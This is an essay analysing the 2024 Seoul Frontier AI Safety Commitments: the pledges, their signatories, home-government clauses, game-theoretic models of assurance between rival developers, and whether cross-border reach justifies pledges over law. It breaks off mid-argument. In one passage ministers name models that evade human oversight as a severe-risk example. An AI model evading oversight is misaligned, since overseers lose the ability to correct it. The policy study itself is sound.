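# Voluntary pledges as a way to reach AI firms in many countries without a treaty

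## The Seoul commitments and the firms that signed them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, better known as the Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises by AI developers about how they will handle the most severe risks of their most advanced models. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The two-day, largely virtual meeting followed the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain had hosted at Bletchley Park six months earlier. Sixteen companies and institutes had agreed to the commitments by the day of the announcement, and Britain added four more to its list of signatories in February 2025.

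The main selling point of the Seoul commitments was that the firms came from many regions. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called it a world first that so many leading companies from so many parts of the globe had accepted the same commitments. No single legislature could have imposed that text on all of them, and supporters of pledges often give this reach as a reason to prefer them to law. The strength of that reason depends partly on what the firms promised, to whom, and what anyone could do if they broke a promise.

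### Pledges, laws and treaties

A pledge is a public promise by a company that no court or regulator can enforce as such. A firm that misleads investors or customers about keeping its pledge may well break securities or consumer law, but a regulator would then be enforcing that statute, with the pledge as evidence. The advantage of a pledge is speed, since it takes effect once executives agree and somebody publishes the list of names, with no vote or ratification. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the Seoul text in a database of AI policy documents, is labeled as proposed but not yet enacted, a status meant for bills, although nobody was ever going to enact the text.

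A national law applies even to people who never agreed to it. A majority in a legislature must pass it, and it usually needs a commencement date and a body to run it. Regulators and courts can then enforce it with orders and fines. For AI, the problem with a national law is its territorial reach, which involves two separate powers that public debate tends to confuse.

A state has fairly wide power to write rules for foreigners. It can legislate about a company on the other side of the world if it has some connection to the conduct, such as a sale to its residents or a harm on its soil. Lawyers call a law extraterritorial when it applies to foreign firms like this, usually because they sell or offer something in the territory. The state's power to enforce such a law is much narrower. British officials cannot search an office in California or seize servers in Beijing unless the American or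 Chinese authorities let them. They can act against a foreign company's subsidiary, bank account or staff within their reach, and above all they can threaten its sales by shutting it out of the British market. The strength of the law therefore depends largely on how much the firm has or sells in the country.

In December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, told the BBC that independent testing of frontier models before release should not be required by law, and that no one country could pass such a law on its own (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). Taken literally, the second claim is wrong, since Parliament can pass the law whenever it has the votes. But Reynolds also worried that developers might respond by keeping their newest models out of Britain. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee,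 holds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Both could be right, because companies can decline to sell on the terms Parliament sets.

The same government had already tried to regulate foreign companies. In October 2026 it tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the clause would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. This is less sweeping than it sounds, since by Smith's own account a developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or a data centre used its model.

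Treaties bind states, so a treaty affects a company only after its government, or the government of a country where it does business, has written the obligations into domestic law. To take effect, a treaty must be negotiated, signed, and then ratified by enough states, each under its own constitution. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, opened a convention on artificial intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed twenty-one signatures and one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) had announced in May. The convention was therefore still not in force two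 years after it opened for signature.

The convention would not reach a developer directly either. When the EU ratified it, the EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies through its own AI Act, for systems that those companies sell, offer or use inside the EU. The treaty would therefore reach those companies through an ordinary law with territorial limits. The firms that signed the Seoul commitments are based in six countries. The United States and Canada have signed the convention, and France comes under it through the EU, but China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have not signed.

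### What the firms promised

Signatories of the Seoul commitments undertake to develop and deploy their frontier AI responsibly and to show how they have done so by publishing a safety framework, a document that explains how the company will assess severe risks and what it will do about them. The deadline was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Publishing a framework is the only duty in the text with a date, and the easiest for an outsider to check, because anyone can look for the framework on the company's website. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one.

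The signatories also affirm a list of practices that many of them already followed. The list sets no measures or deadlines. They promise to attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming) and to guard the weights of unreleased models against hackers and insiders. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The signatories also promise to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models can and cannot do.

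The core of the text is three outcomes, under which sit eight numbered commitments.

Outcome 1, on managing risk, contains commitments I to V. Under commitment I, firms assess a model's risks across its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under commitment II, they set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. They also explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples, and monitor how close a model is to reaching them. Commitment III is to specify the measures that will keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or tightening security around its weights. Commitment IV applies if a model reaches a threshold despite these measures. A firm will continue to develop and deploy the model only if the firm assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold,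 and it will not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard can achieve that. Commitment V is to keep investing in the ability to carry out the first four.

Outcome 2, accountability, consists of commitment VI, under which firms will adhere to the first five commitments, make people inside the company responsible for them, and provide the resources. Outcome 3, transparency, covers commitments VII and VIII. Commitment VII is to report publicly on how the firm is implementing the other commitments. Commitment VIII is to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the firm's risks and in judging whether its framework is adequate and whether the firm has kept to it. A firm that involved none of them could satisfy commitment VIII by saying so.

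Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for one of its models to give a novice serious help in making a pathogen. It writes this down as a threshold and tests each new model against it. If a model fails, the company trains it to refuse such requests, puts filters around it and tests again. The company may release the model if it now judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold, and it has promised to stop if nothing it tries gets the risk that low. A company that followed this procedure honestly would be doing something valuable, but the company itself sets the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

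Firms set their own thresholds, which matters most for the promise to stop, because a firm that sets its threshold very high can keep that promise without ever giving anything up. The promise is the strongest in the text, and the British government put it near the top of its press release. In the same release, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, specifically welcomed the promise and added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. The drafters seem to have seen the danger of vagueness, since they included a closing note that it should be possible to assess whether a firm has breached its thresholds, but they did not specify who would make that assessment.

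Because the science is young, the firms' approaches to all eight commitments "may evolve", provided the firms explain the changes and their reasons in public updates. On a fair reading, a company about to cross one of its own thresholds could move the threshold, publish its reasons and remain within the text. Outcome 1 would still oblige it to manage its risks effectively, but the company would again be the judge of whether it had. This flexibility had a decent rationale in May 2024, when nobody knew how to measure most of these risks and a fixed number might have been outdated within a year.

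Firms also judge for themselves whether disclosing information to the public would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and may withhold it if so. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight commitments, where it qualifies testing during training, outside evaluation, government advice on thresholds and the sharing of confidential detail.

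The definition of frontier AI also limits the commitments, which apply only to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A signatory whose best model trails the leaders by a year could argue that it has no frontier model and that most of the commitments therefore don't apply to it. A model that qualified when it was released might also stop qualifying once better ones appeared. The text contains no mechanism for settling either question.

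### The home government

When the signatories refer to a particular government, they nearly always mean the "home government", which they define as "the government of the country in which the organisation is headquartered". This is the US government for OpenAI, the French government for Mistral, and the Chinese government for Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories.

Under commitment I, firms assessing a model should consider the results of evaluations by independent third parties, their home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". Under commitment II, they should define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including home governments as appropriate, and align those thresholds with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party. Under commitment VII, a firm that withholds details from the public should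 still share them with trusted actors, including its home government or a body that government appoints.

The arrangement probably made a common text possible. An American company, let alone a Chinese one, would be unlikely to agree to give its unpublished test results to a foreign state as a condition of signing. The drawback is that the same promise means different things in practice for the twenty signatories, because each looks to its own government for advice on where to set its risk thresholds.

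Of the two governments that brokered the commitments, South Korea is the home government of two signatories, Naver and Samsung, while Britain is the home government of none. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London, and the British press release lists the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind", but Google has its headquarters in California, so its home government is the American one. Britain can still take part if a firm treats the AI Security Institute, the British state's testing body, as a trusted actor, or if the American government names the institute as an appropriate evaluator.

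The Seoul commitments do not oblige a signatory to admit British or South Korean inspectors, hand over a model for testing, or report to either government. They have no secretariat, review date, complaints procedure or way to remove a firm from the list of signatories. Even a firm's home government gets only a chance to be heard, and any power South Korea has to inspect Naver or Samsung comes from Korean law.

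British ministers have more or less confirmed this in answers to Parliament. In July 2025 an MP asked what the government was doing to make sure the signatories honoured their commitments. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, answered that the government expected them to stand by their agreements and that the AI Security Institute was in ongoing discussions with all major developers about their frameworks. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the exchange. Another question that day concerned Google's compliance in relation to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), Clark gave much the same answer and welcomed a framework that Google had recently published, but did not say whether Google had complied.

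A harder question followed in January 2026, about what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model's release if the institute judged that it posed a serious risk of helping people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the same department, pointed to the Procurement Act, under which the state can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and to existing protections against chemical and biological incidents. Neither would stop a company from releasing the model to everyone else, so Britain would be relying on commitment IV and the company's own interpretation of its threshold to prevent that.

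The government apparently once meant to change this. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports of a planned bill that would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* still found no legislative framework for frontier AI in Britain. The committee, which Byrne chairs, wrote that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when its assessment of a model differs from the company's. The committee added that most developers of the most advanced models are in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

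### Twenty signatories in six countries

The first sixteen names appeared on the day of the summit. The other four appeared on 7 February 2025, when the UK government updated its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Paris summit opened three days later, so these four firms joined the list shortly before safety frameworks were due.

| Headquarters | First sixteen, May 2024 | Later additions, February 2025 | Total |
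|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA | 11 |
| China | Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI | 3 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | none | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | none | 2 |
| Canada | Cohere | none | 1 |
| France | Mistral AI | none | 1 |

Eleven of the twenty signatories are American. A single federal statute could have bound them without raising any question of extraterritorial reach, but no American law could have covered the other nine as simply. The firms added later came from countries already on the list, and they raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, led its report with that increase.

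The twenty signatories also differ in what they do. The Technology Innovation Institute is a state-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi that publishes open models. NVIDIA mainly designs the chips that other companies use to train their models, and Samsung is best known for phones and memory. MiniMax makes chatbots that play characters, among other things, while Magic, a Californian start-up, wants to reach human-level AI by automating programming. Given how the commitments define frontier AI, some signatories probably had no frontier model when they signed.

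The reach of a pledge or law on paper, meaning the firms that have signed it or fall within its wording, therefore differs from its reach in practice, meaning the firms that changed their conduct because of it. A list of names is no evidence of reach in practice.

The firms that did not sign are as informative as those that did, particularly in China. DeepSeek did not sign, although its cheap and capable model had caused NVIDIA's share price to fall sharply shortly before NVIDIA joined. Alibaba and Tencent did not sign either, although MLex noted that both had invested in the signatories MiniMax and Zhipu.

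### What the governments signed

Governments at the summit also agreed texts of their own. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces them. On 21 May, leaders of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration. The next day, ministers from twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed a longer Ministerial Statement.

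The leaders mention the company pledge in a single clause of their declaration, where they "note" it. Elsewhere in the declaration they "welcome" a statement of intent on cooperation in safety science and "support" work on an earlier code of conduct for AI developers. Diplomats choose such verbs with care, so "note" looks deliberately weaker. No government promised in the declaration to monitor the companies or enforce the pledge.

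The ministers recognised that they had a role in setting up frameworks to manage frontier AI risks in their own jurisdictions, and they planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which those risks would become severe. Their examples were models that help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. The companies' frameworks were due by the same summit, so the firms had to write their thresholds while the governments were still working out what a threshold should be.

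China's government signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement. It took part in the ministers' meetings without joining the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* says Chinese representatives signed the ministerial statement, but the official list of signatories, which is better evidence, does not include China. The United Arab Emirates joined the ministers' statement but not the leaders' declaration. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) observes that the signatories of most of the summit's government statements were Western-allied democracies. It describes the presence of both Chinese and American companies on the corporate list as particularly significant,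 because the two countries have strong AI industries and regulate technology differently.

The companies that signed included some from two countries whose governments had not signed the leaders' declaration. Zhipu, a Chinese signatory, promised to align its thresholds with the international agreements its home government has joined. That promise does not extend to whatever the ministers in Seoul went on to agree about thresholds, because China had not signed it.

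## The case that reach across borders justifies pledges

People who defend pledges see an advantage in cases like Zhipu's, where a company promises something before its government has agreed to anything.

The host governments made this point on the day of the announcement. In the UK government's press release, Sunak said the commitments set a precedent for global standards on AI safety. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, counted "better representation across the globe" among the gains since Bletchley. Lee Jong-ho, the South Korean science minister, gave the clearest reason when he said that AI safety "cannot be achieved by the efforts of a single country or company alone". He is right, but his premise supports a treaty just as well as a pledge. It favours pledges only if a treaty is unavailable or will come too late.

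The British technology department cited the pledges' international reach even when a journalist asked about something else. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that the magazine asked when the department would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough given a Politico report that three of the four developers that had promised Britain access to their models before release had not yet provided it. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", listed the regions the companies came from, and repeated the line about global standards. The reply gave no date for mandatory commitments and did not address the missing access. It is a poor answer because the number of countries on a list doesn't show whether the companies will keep their promises.

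Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, made a better case in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), written two weeks before the Paris summit. By then the American and Chinese governments had agreed on almost nothing about frontier AI, apart from a statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should make the decisions about using nuclear weapons. But leading developers in the two countries had made rather similar promises. Singer suggested that the companies could provide "temporary scaffolding" until their governments set up something permanent.

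Singer's claim is more modest than the ministers' and easier to defend. He called voluntary commitments a floor, not a replacement for regulation. If a pledge is a stopgap for years in which no treaty is on offer, the relevant comparison is with no agreement at all, and even a pledge that achieves little can be better than that. Singer also said the commitments would be of limited use without companies from one of the two countries that matter most. The organisers evidently agreed, since they approached Chinese companies before the summit, though with little success.

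### How a pledge crosses a border

A pledge covering both OpenAI and Zhipu needs the consent of the two companies, while a treaty would need the consent of the US and Chinese governments, each of which would worry about inspections, precedent and what the other might be hiding. Zhipu's signature does not commit the Chinese government to anything or concede any authority to Britain. The Chinese government presumably had to tolerate the signature, but a government can let a company make many pledges that it would never sign itself.

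Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal described this route in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (2009), long before anyone tried it on AI. They looked at workers' rights, human rights and the environment, where treaties had failed to regulate international business adequately. Companies and campaign groups had responded by setting up voluntary schemes whose rules apply directly to firms, without passing through states. Such rules are soft law, a loose term for norms that lack full legal force, precise wording or a court to interpret them.

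Abbott and Snidal like this approach partly because it demands less of states, but they think governments and international organisations still have to "orchestrate" the schemes, which means steering and supporting them instead of writing and enforcing the rules themselves. They found far too little of this. Their follow-up, *International regulation without international government* (2010), gives the example of the United Nations Environment Programme, which helped to create a private body that sets standards for company reporting. Britain and South Korea orchestrated the Seoul commitments up to the day of the announcement, when they brought the companies together and published the list, but they set up very little to steer the scheme afterwards.

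A company's pledge also needs no ratification. In *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson argued that states often choose a memorandum or a joint declaration over a treaty because informal deals are quick and quiet, avoid the political obstacles of ratification, and are easier to change or abandon. The longer text of his article in Simmons and Steinberg's reader *International Law and International Relations* (2007) gives examples of the delays that states avoid this way. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years to complete. SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, took seven, and the Senate still did not ratify it. By contrast, companies made the Seoul commitments six months after the Bletchley summit.

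Lipson's point about flexibility applies fairly well to companies. States hesitate to sign rigid long-term bargains when they can't tell who will gain from them, and the provision in the Seoul commitments that approaches "may evolve" made signing less risky for AI developers. The ministers, however, wanted as much publicity for the commitments as they could get, and this probably made the promises somewhat harder to break.

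The Seoul text lets each firm set its own thresholds, so the laws of the six home countries did not have to match. Each company can write a framework that suits its own legal system, whereas a single limit would have had to fit six sets of rules on trade secrets, liability and national security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) say one advantage of voluntary measures is that they can bring companies' approaches closer together across different legal and political systems. They also warn that a company can sign, look responsible and change nothing.

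Once the text is public, people with no legal standing can use it. An engineer at Samsung who thinks a release is premature can ask which threshold the team tested the model against. A bank choosing between two suppliers can ask both for their safety frameworks, and a company that has a framework can embarrass a rival that doesn't. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether each company was doing enough. Before Seoul, a developer accused of carelessness could reply that it followed its own principles. A signatory now has to answer the same eight points as its competitors, though it can do so in its own way.

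### Assurance between rivals

The best argument for reach may be about competition, though the ministers did not spell it out. Safety work takes time and money, and a company that holds back a model for three months to repair a safeguard may lose customers to a foreign rival that doesn't do the same. The company will be more willing to wait if the rival has also promised to do so and the company believes the promise. A law that binds only domestic firms cannot assure the company that its foreign rivals will wait too.

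Suppose companies A and B, in different countries, each have a new model with a faulty safeguard. Each can delay release until the safeguard works or release the model immediately. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each pair.

| | B delays | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A releases at once** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if both delay, since neither loses ground to the other and the public has no accident to blame on them. If A expects B to delay, A does better by delaying too, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If A expects B to release at once, A does better by doing the same, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. In this situation, which game theorists call an assurance game, two companies that would both rather delay can both release early only because neither trusts the other.

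A's choice depends on the probability, p, that it assigns to B delaying. Delaying is worth 4p to A on average, and releasing at once is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so delaying is better when p is above two-thirds. If A thinks B is as likely to delay as not, A releases at once, because that is worth 2.5 and delaying is worth 2. If B then signs a pledge and A's estimate rises to 0.8, delaying is worth 3.2 and releasing 2.8, so A delays, and a pledge signed abroad has changed its conduct without any law. But if A is sceptical and its estimate rises only to 0.6, releasing is worth 2.6 and delaying 2.4, so A still releases at once despite the pledge.

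All of this depends on a company gaining fairly little by releasing alone. Suppose it could capture the market that way and earn 5 instead of 3. A would then do better by releasing at once whatever B did, even if A trusted B completely. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Abbott and Snidal define the voluntary schemes they study as attempts to deal with incentives of this kind.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a pledge helps only if signatories lose something by breaking it. Suppose any signatory that releases early loses 1.5 because its reputation suffers and staff and customers leave. Releasing at once is then worth 3.5 to A if B delays and 0.5 if B does not, so A prefers to delay whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to delay. If the loss were below 1, A would release at once even if it were certain that B would delay.

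Lipson's work suggests some caution about how large that loss will be. He argued that treaties make promises more credible because a state visibly stakes its reputation on them, and that informal agreements are generally less reliable because less reputation is at stake. The damage from a breach also depends on whether anybody notices it and how clear the promise was. The Seoul commitments are quite visible for an informal agreement, with a public list of signatories and a press release quoting many executives, but they are so unclear that a signatory has a lot of room to argue that it has not breached them.

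Lipson also noticed that promises are weakest when an immediate gain seems more important than future reputation. He had in mind alliances on the eve of war. A developer whose rival is about to release a better model is in a similar position, and this is when a promise to delay matters most.

A has less reason to wait when it has more competitors. Suppose A has five rivals, each 90 per cent likely to delay, independently of the others, and that a single early release is enough to spoil the benefit of waiting. The chance that all five delay is 0.9 to the fifth power, about 59 per cent, which is below the two-thirds that A needs in the first table. Pledges can therefore assure A only if nearly every serious competitor signs and is believed. This is a good reason to want a long list of signatories from many countries, and it makes the absence of a company like DeepSeek damaging.

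### Breadth and depth

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that for a wide class of problems, an agreement can include more members without becoming weaker if members can adopt different policies. People often suspect that organisers have to weaken an agreement to bring in reluctant members, but the paper argues that this trade-off arises when every member has to adopt the same policy.

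Gilligan starts from a model by other scholars in which countries vote on a common limit for pollution. If eleven countries, ranked from cleanest to dirtiest, all join, the sixth is the median voter and gets the limit it prefers. If only the five cleanest join, the third is the median voter and the limit is stricter. Keeping countries out therefore makes the agreement deeper. Gilligan accepts that this happens when members must share a single policy, as in Europe's monetary union, which has one money supply.

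In his own model, one country proposes a list of members and a pollution level for each. If any listed country refuses, there is no treaty in that round and the bargaining starts again. Once they have a treaty, the members punish a cheat by going back to their old pollution levels for a while.

Gilligan works through an example with five countries. Without a treaty, four of them would emit 1 unit of pollution each and the fifth would emit 2. Under a treaty that includes all five, the fifth country comes down to 1.34, the cleaner country that proposes the treaty to 0.51 and the other three to 0.11 each, for a total of about 2.2. If the four cleaner countries shut out the fifth, it stays at 2, the proposer cuts to 0.47 and the other three cut only to 0.33 each, so the total is about 3.5. Surprisingly, the four cleaner countries together pollute more without the reluctant member (1.47 units)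 than with it (0.84), because they make their deepest cuts in exchange for its modest one.

At first sight, the Seoul commitments fit Gilligan's condition very well. Signatories set their own thresholds and need not measure the same thing. AGORA's copy of the text allows them to define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model is used. Anthropic does not have to loosen its thresholds for G42 to join. The organisers therefore had no reason on this point to keep hesitant companies out, and it is a mistake to infer from the list of twenty signatories alone that the thresholds must be weak.

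Every signatory to the Seoul commitments had to accept the same wording. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "if at all" look like the dilution that the older theory predicts. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that depth has several dimensions, so a simple choice between depth and participation is probably misleading. That seems right for Seoul, where the promise to stop is ambitious but the arrangements for checking it are thin.

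More importantly, Gilligan's countries bargain over their levels. The fifth country joins by agreeing to 1.34, and the others cut more deeply in return. In Seoul, the companies signed first and each chose its own thresholds afterwards. A company could pick the equivalent of 2, change nothing and remain a signatory in good standing. Without an exchange, adding a reluctant company need not weaken the others' thresholds, but it gives the others no reason to tighten them.

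The Seoul commitments also differ from Gilligan's treaty in how they are enforced and who joins. His treaty holds together because members can punish a cheat, whereas a Seoul signatory has no agreed response to a rival's breach except perhaps to loosen its own thresholds, which would make everybody less safe. In his example, the fifth country would be slightly better off outside the treaty, where it would benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. It joins only because he assumes that a single refusal blocks the whole deal, which he admits is a limitation. No company's refusal would have blocked the Seoul commitments, so those with the most to gain from staying out could do so.

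Some of the worst AI risks depend mainly on the least careful developer, unlike pollution, which adds up across countries. If one widely available model helps a novice make a pathogen, strict thresholds at nineteen other companies do not undo the damage. Gilligan acknowledges that his result may not hold when the purpose of cooperating is to agree on a single policy, and thresholds for catastrophic misuse are arguably close to that case.

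Letting every company choose its own measure makes it harder to have common standards. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, welcomed the commitments in the British press release but said that thresholds need to be interoperable, so that they protect other people as well as the company's own users. Suppose one company sets its threshold at a model that gives serious help to a novice, a second sets it at a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and a third considers only the models it offers to the public. An outsider could perhaps check each company against its own promise but could not tell which was the strictest.

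This weakens the common yardstick that Garfinkel hoped for, and it weakens the assurance argument even more. The freedom that made it easy for companies to sign also means they learn less from one another's signatures. If A cannot work out what B's threshold would require B to do, B's signature should barely change A's estimate of whether B will delay.

Shared thresholds would fix much of this. Ministers have agreed to develop them, which the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) describes as a first. But this work requires governments to agree, which the company pledge did not, and China did not join.

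### What reach adds

How much a pledge gains from its reach depends on three quantities, and one can write the gain as their product:

**what reach adds = N × s × d**

Here N is the number of signatories that no legislature willing to regulate them can bind, s is the share of those firms that changed their conduct because they signed, and d is the average size of that change, from 0 (no change) to 1 (going from doing nothing in the commitments to doing everything in them).

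N is usually smaller than the number of signatories because it excludes any firm on which some legislature is willing and able to impose equivalent rules. A legislature can regulate firms based in its country, and it can reach foreign firms by controlling access to its market. The eleven American signatories therefore count towards N only while Congress is unwilling to act and no foreign legislature can reach them. This means N can shrink after an election even if the signatories stay the same.

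The share s is the hardest to observe because it depends on what the firm would have done anyway. OpenAI's vice-president Anna Makanju pointed out in the press release that the company had adopted its safety framework the year before the summit, so the framework's existence alone adds nothing to s. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions soon after making a commitment, for example within six months, partly to show whether they behaved differently because of it. A high rate of compliance would not show that pledges had changed what firms did. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, whose article also appears in Simmons and Steinberg's reader, argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done without them.

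Suppose, purely for illustration, that eight of the twenty signatories are beyond the reach of any legislature willing to act, that a quarter of those eight changed their conduct because they signed, and that each of these two companies moved 0.3 of the way from no observance to full observance. The pledge's reach across borders then adds 8 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, or 60% of what one company would contribute through full observance. Recruiting four more companies of the same kind would raise the figure to 0.9, while getting half of the original eight to change their conduct would raise it to 1.2. Governments tend to announce new signatories, which at best increases the number of companies beyond legislatures' reach that have signed, but in this example they would gain more by getting a larger share of those companies to change their conduct.

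The formula is crude because it gives a phone maker the same weight as a laboratory with one of the world's best models, and it leaves out any assurance effect on firms that a legislature can already bind. For example, a South Korean company might take more care because a Chinese rival had signed. If there were evidence of that gain, one would have to add it separately.

Even a result of 0.6 would probably make a two-day summit worthwhile. It would justify going without a law only if the law would have changed less than the pledge did or driven away the companies that signed.

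## The case that reach is an excuse

Critics of voluntary AI governance doubt that governments ever compared pledges with the alternatives. They suspect that ministers chose pledges to avoid regulating AI companies, then pointed to the long list of countries because it made the choice look sensible.

Francine Bennett was interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, during the Seoul summit. She welcomed the effort to set norms but objected to companies deciding for themselves what was dangerous and what to do about it. She wanted regulation, and institutions that could set limits on behalf of the people affected. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, was harsher about an American pledge in 2026. Duball quotes him in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as saying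 that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm to Americans.

These are complaints that pledges are too weak. The charge that reach is an excuse needs separate evidence, because a government that chose a poor policy may still have chosen it for the reason it gave.

### Excuses and weak reasons

A rationalization is a reason someone gives for a choice that isn't why they made it. A weak reason may be exactly why they made the choice, but it doesn't support the choice well. Suppose someone takes the train from London to Edinburgh because she is afraid of flying, but tells her colleagues that she wants to cut her emissions. She is rationalizing, even though cutting emissions is a good reason to take the train. If she had taken the train because she wrongly believed it was the quickest way, and said so, she would have been giving a bad reason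 honestly.

A critic of the Seoul commitments therefore has two separate claims to prove. The first, that reach doesn't justify relying on pledges, is a matter of logic. The second, that reach wasn't why the governments that cited it chose pledges, depends on how those governments behaved. Proving the second wouldn't make pledges a worse policy, because motive matters mainly for predicting what a government will do next. A government that chose pledges because it couldn't bind foreign companies should be willing to legislate for the companies it can bind, while one that never wanted a law will find another reason to avoid legislating once it can no longer cite reach.

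### Eleven firms under one legislature

The twenty signatories of the Seoul text have six home governments between them, and each government could have written the same eight commitments into law for its own companies, without a treaty. No single legislature could have imposed the text on all twenty, but the same is true of almost any rule. No parliament can ban drunk driving everywhere, so each country passes its own ban instead of asking drivers to sign pledges.

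Acting alone, Congress could have bound the eleven American signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the strongest models on the market. Another three are from South Korea and France, where AI laws of some kind now apply. The Chinese government, which readily gives technology companies orders, could bind three more.

The six laws might never have passed, because each legislature would hesitate to burden its own companies while their foreign competitors stayed free. But a company would hesitate to sign an equally burdensome pledge for the same reason. If it signs readily, the pledge probably requires less of it than the law would.

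### Adding a pledge and preferring one

A government without a treaty can do nothing, broker a pledge, pass a law, or combine a pledge with a law. Reach is a good reason to prefer a pledge to nothing, and to prefer the combination to a law alone, since the pledge brings in foreign companies that the law would miss. But it is no reason to prefer a pledge alone to the combination, because the pledge covers the foreign companies in both cases.

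This seems to be the most damaging point against the argument from reach, and it doesn't depend on anybody's motives. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a quarter of signatories change their conduct because of the pledge, and that each moves 0.3 of the way to full observance. The average gain is 0.075 per signatory, or 1.5 across all twenty. Suppose Congress also passes a law that moves each of the eleven American companies 0.4 of the way. The law contributes 4.4 and the pledge still contributes about 0.7 from the other nine companies, for a total of roughly 5.1. Even if the American law somehow caused all nine foreign companies to abandon the pledge, the total would be 4.4, nearly three times what the pledge achieves alone.

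The figure of 0.4 may be too high. A badly written statute could push companies into filling in forms instead of testing models, and at worst could leave them less careful than before. With these numbers, though, the law does more than the pledge among American companies if it moves them by more than 0.075 on average. Somebody who wants only the pledge therefore has to argue that the law would be nearly useless or harmful. That may sometimes be true, but it depends on the quality of the law rather than on how many countries the pledge reaches.

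Defenders of pledges have a better reply, which is that pledges and legislation interfere with each other. Companies sign pledges partly to avoid legislation. If a government legislates after they sign, companies may refuse to sign the next pledge, including foreign companies that its laws can't reach.

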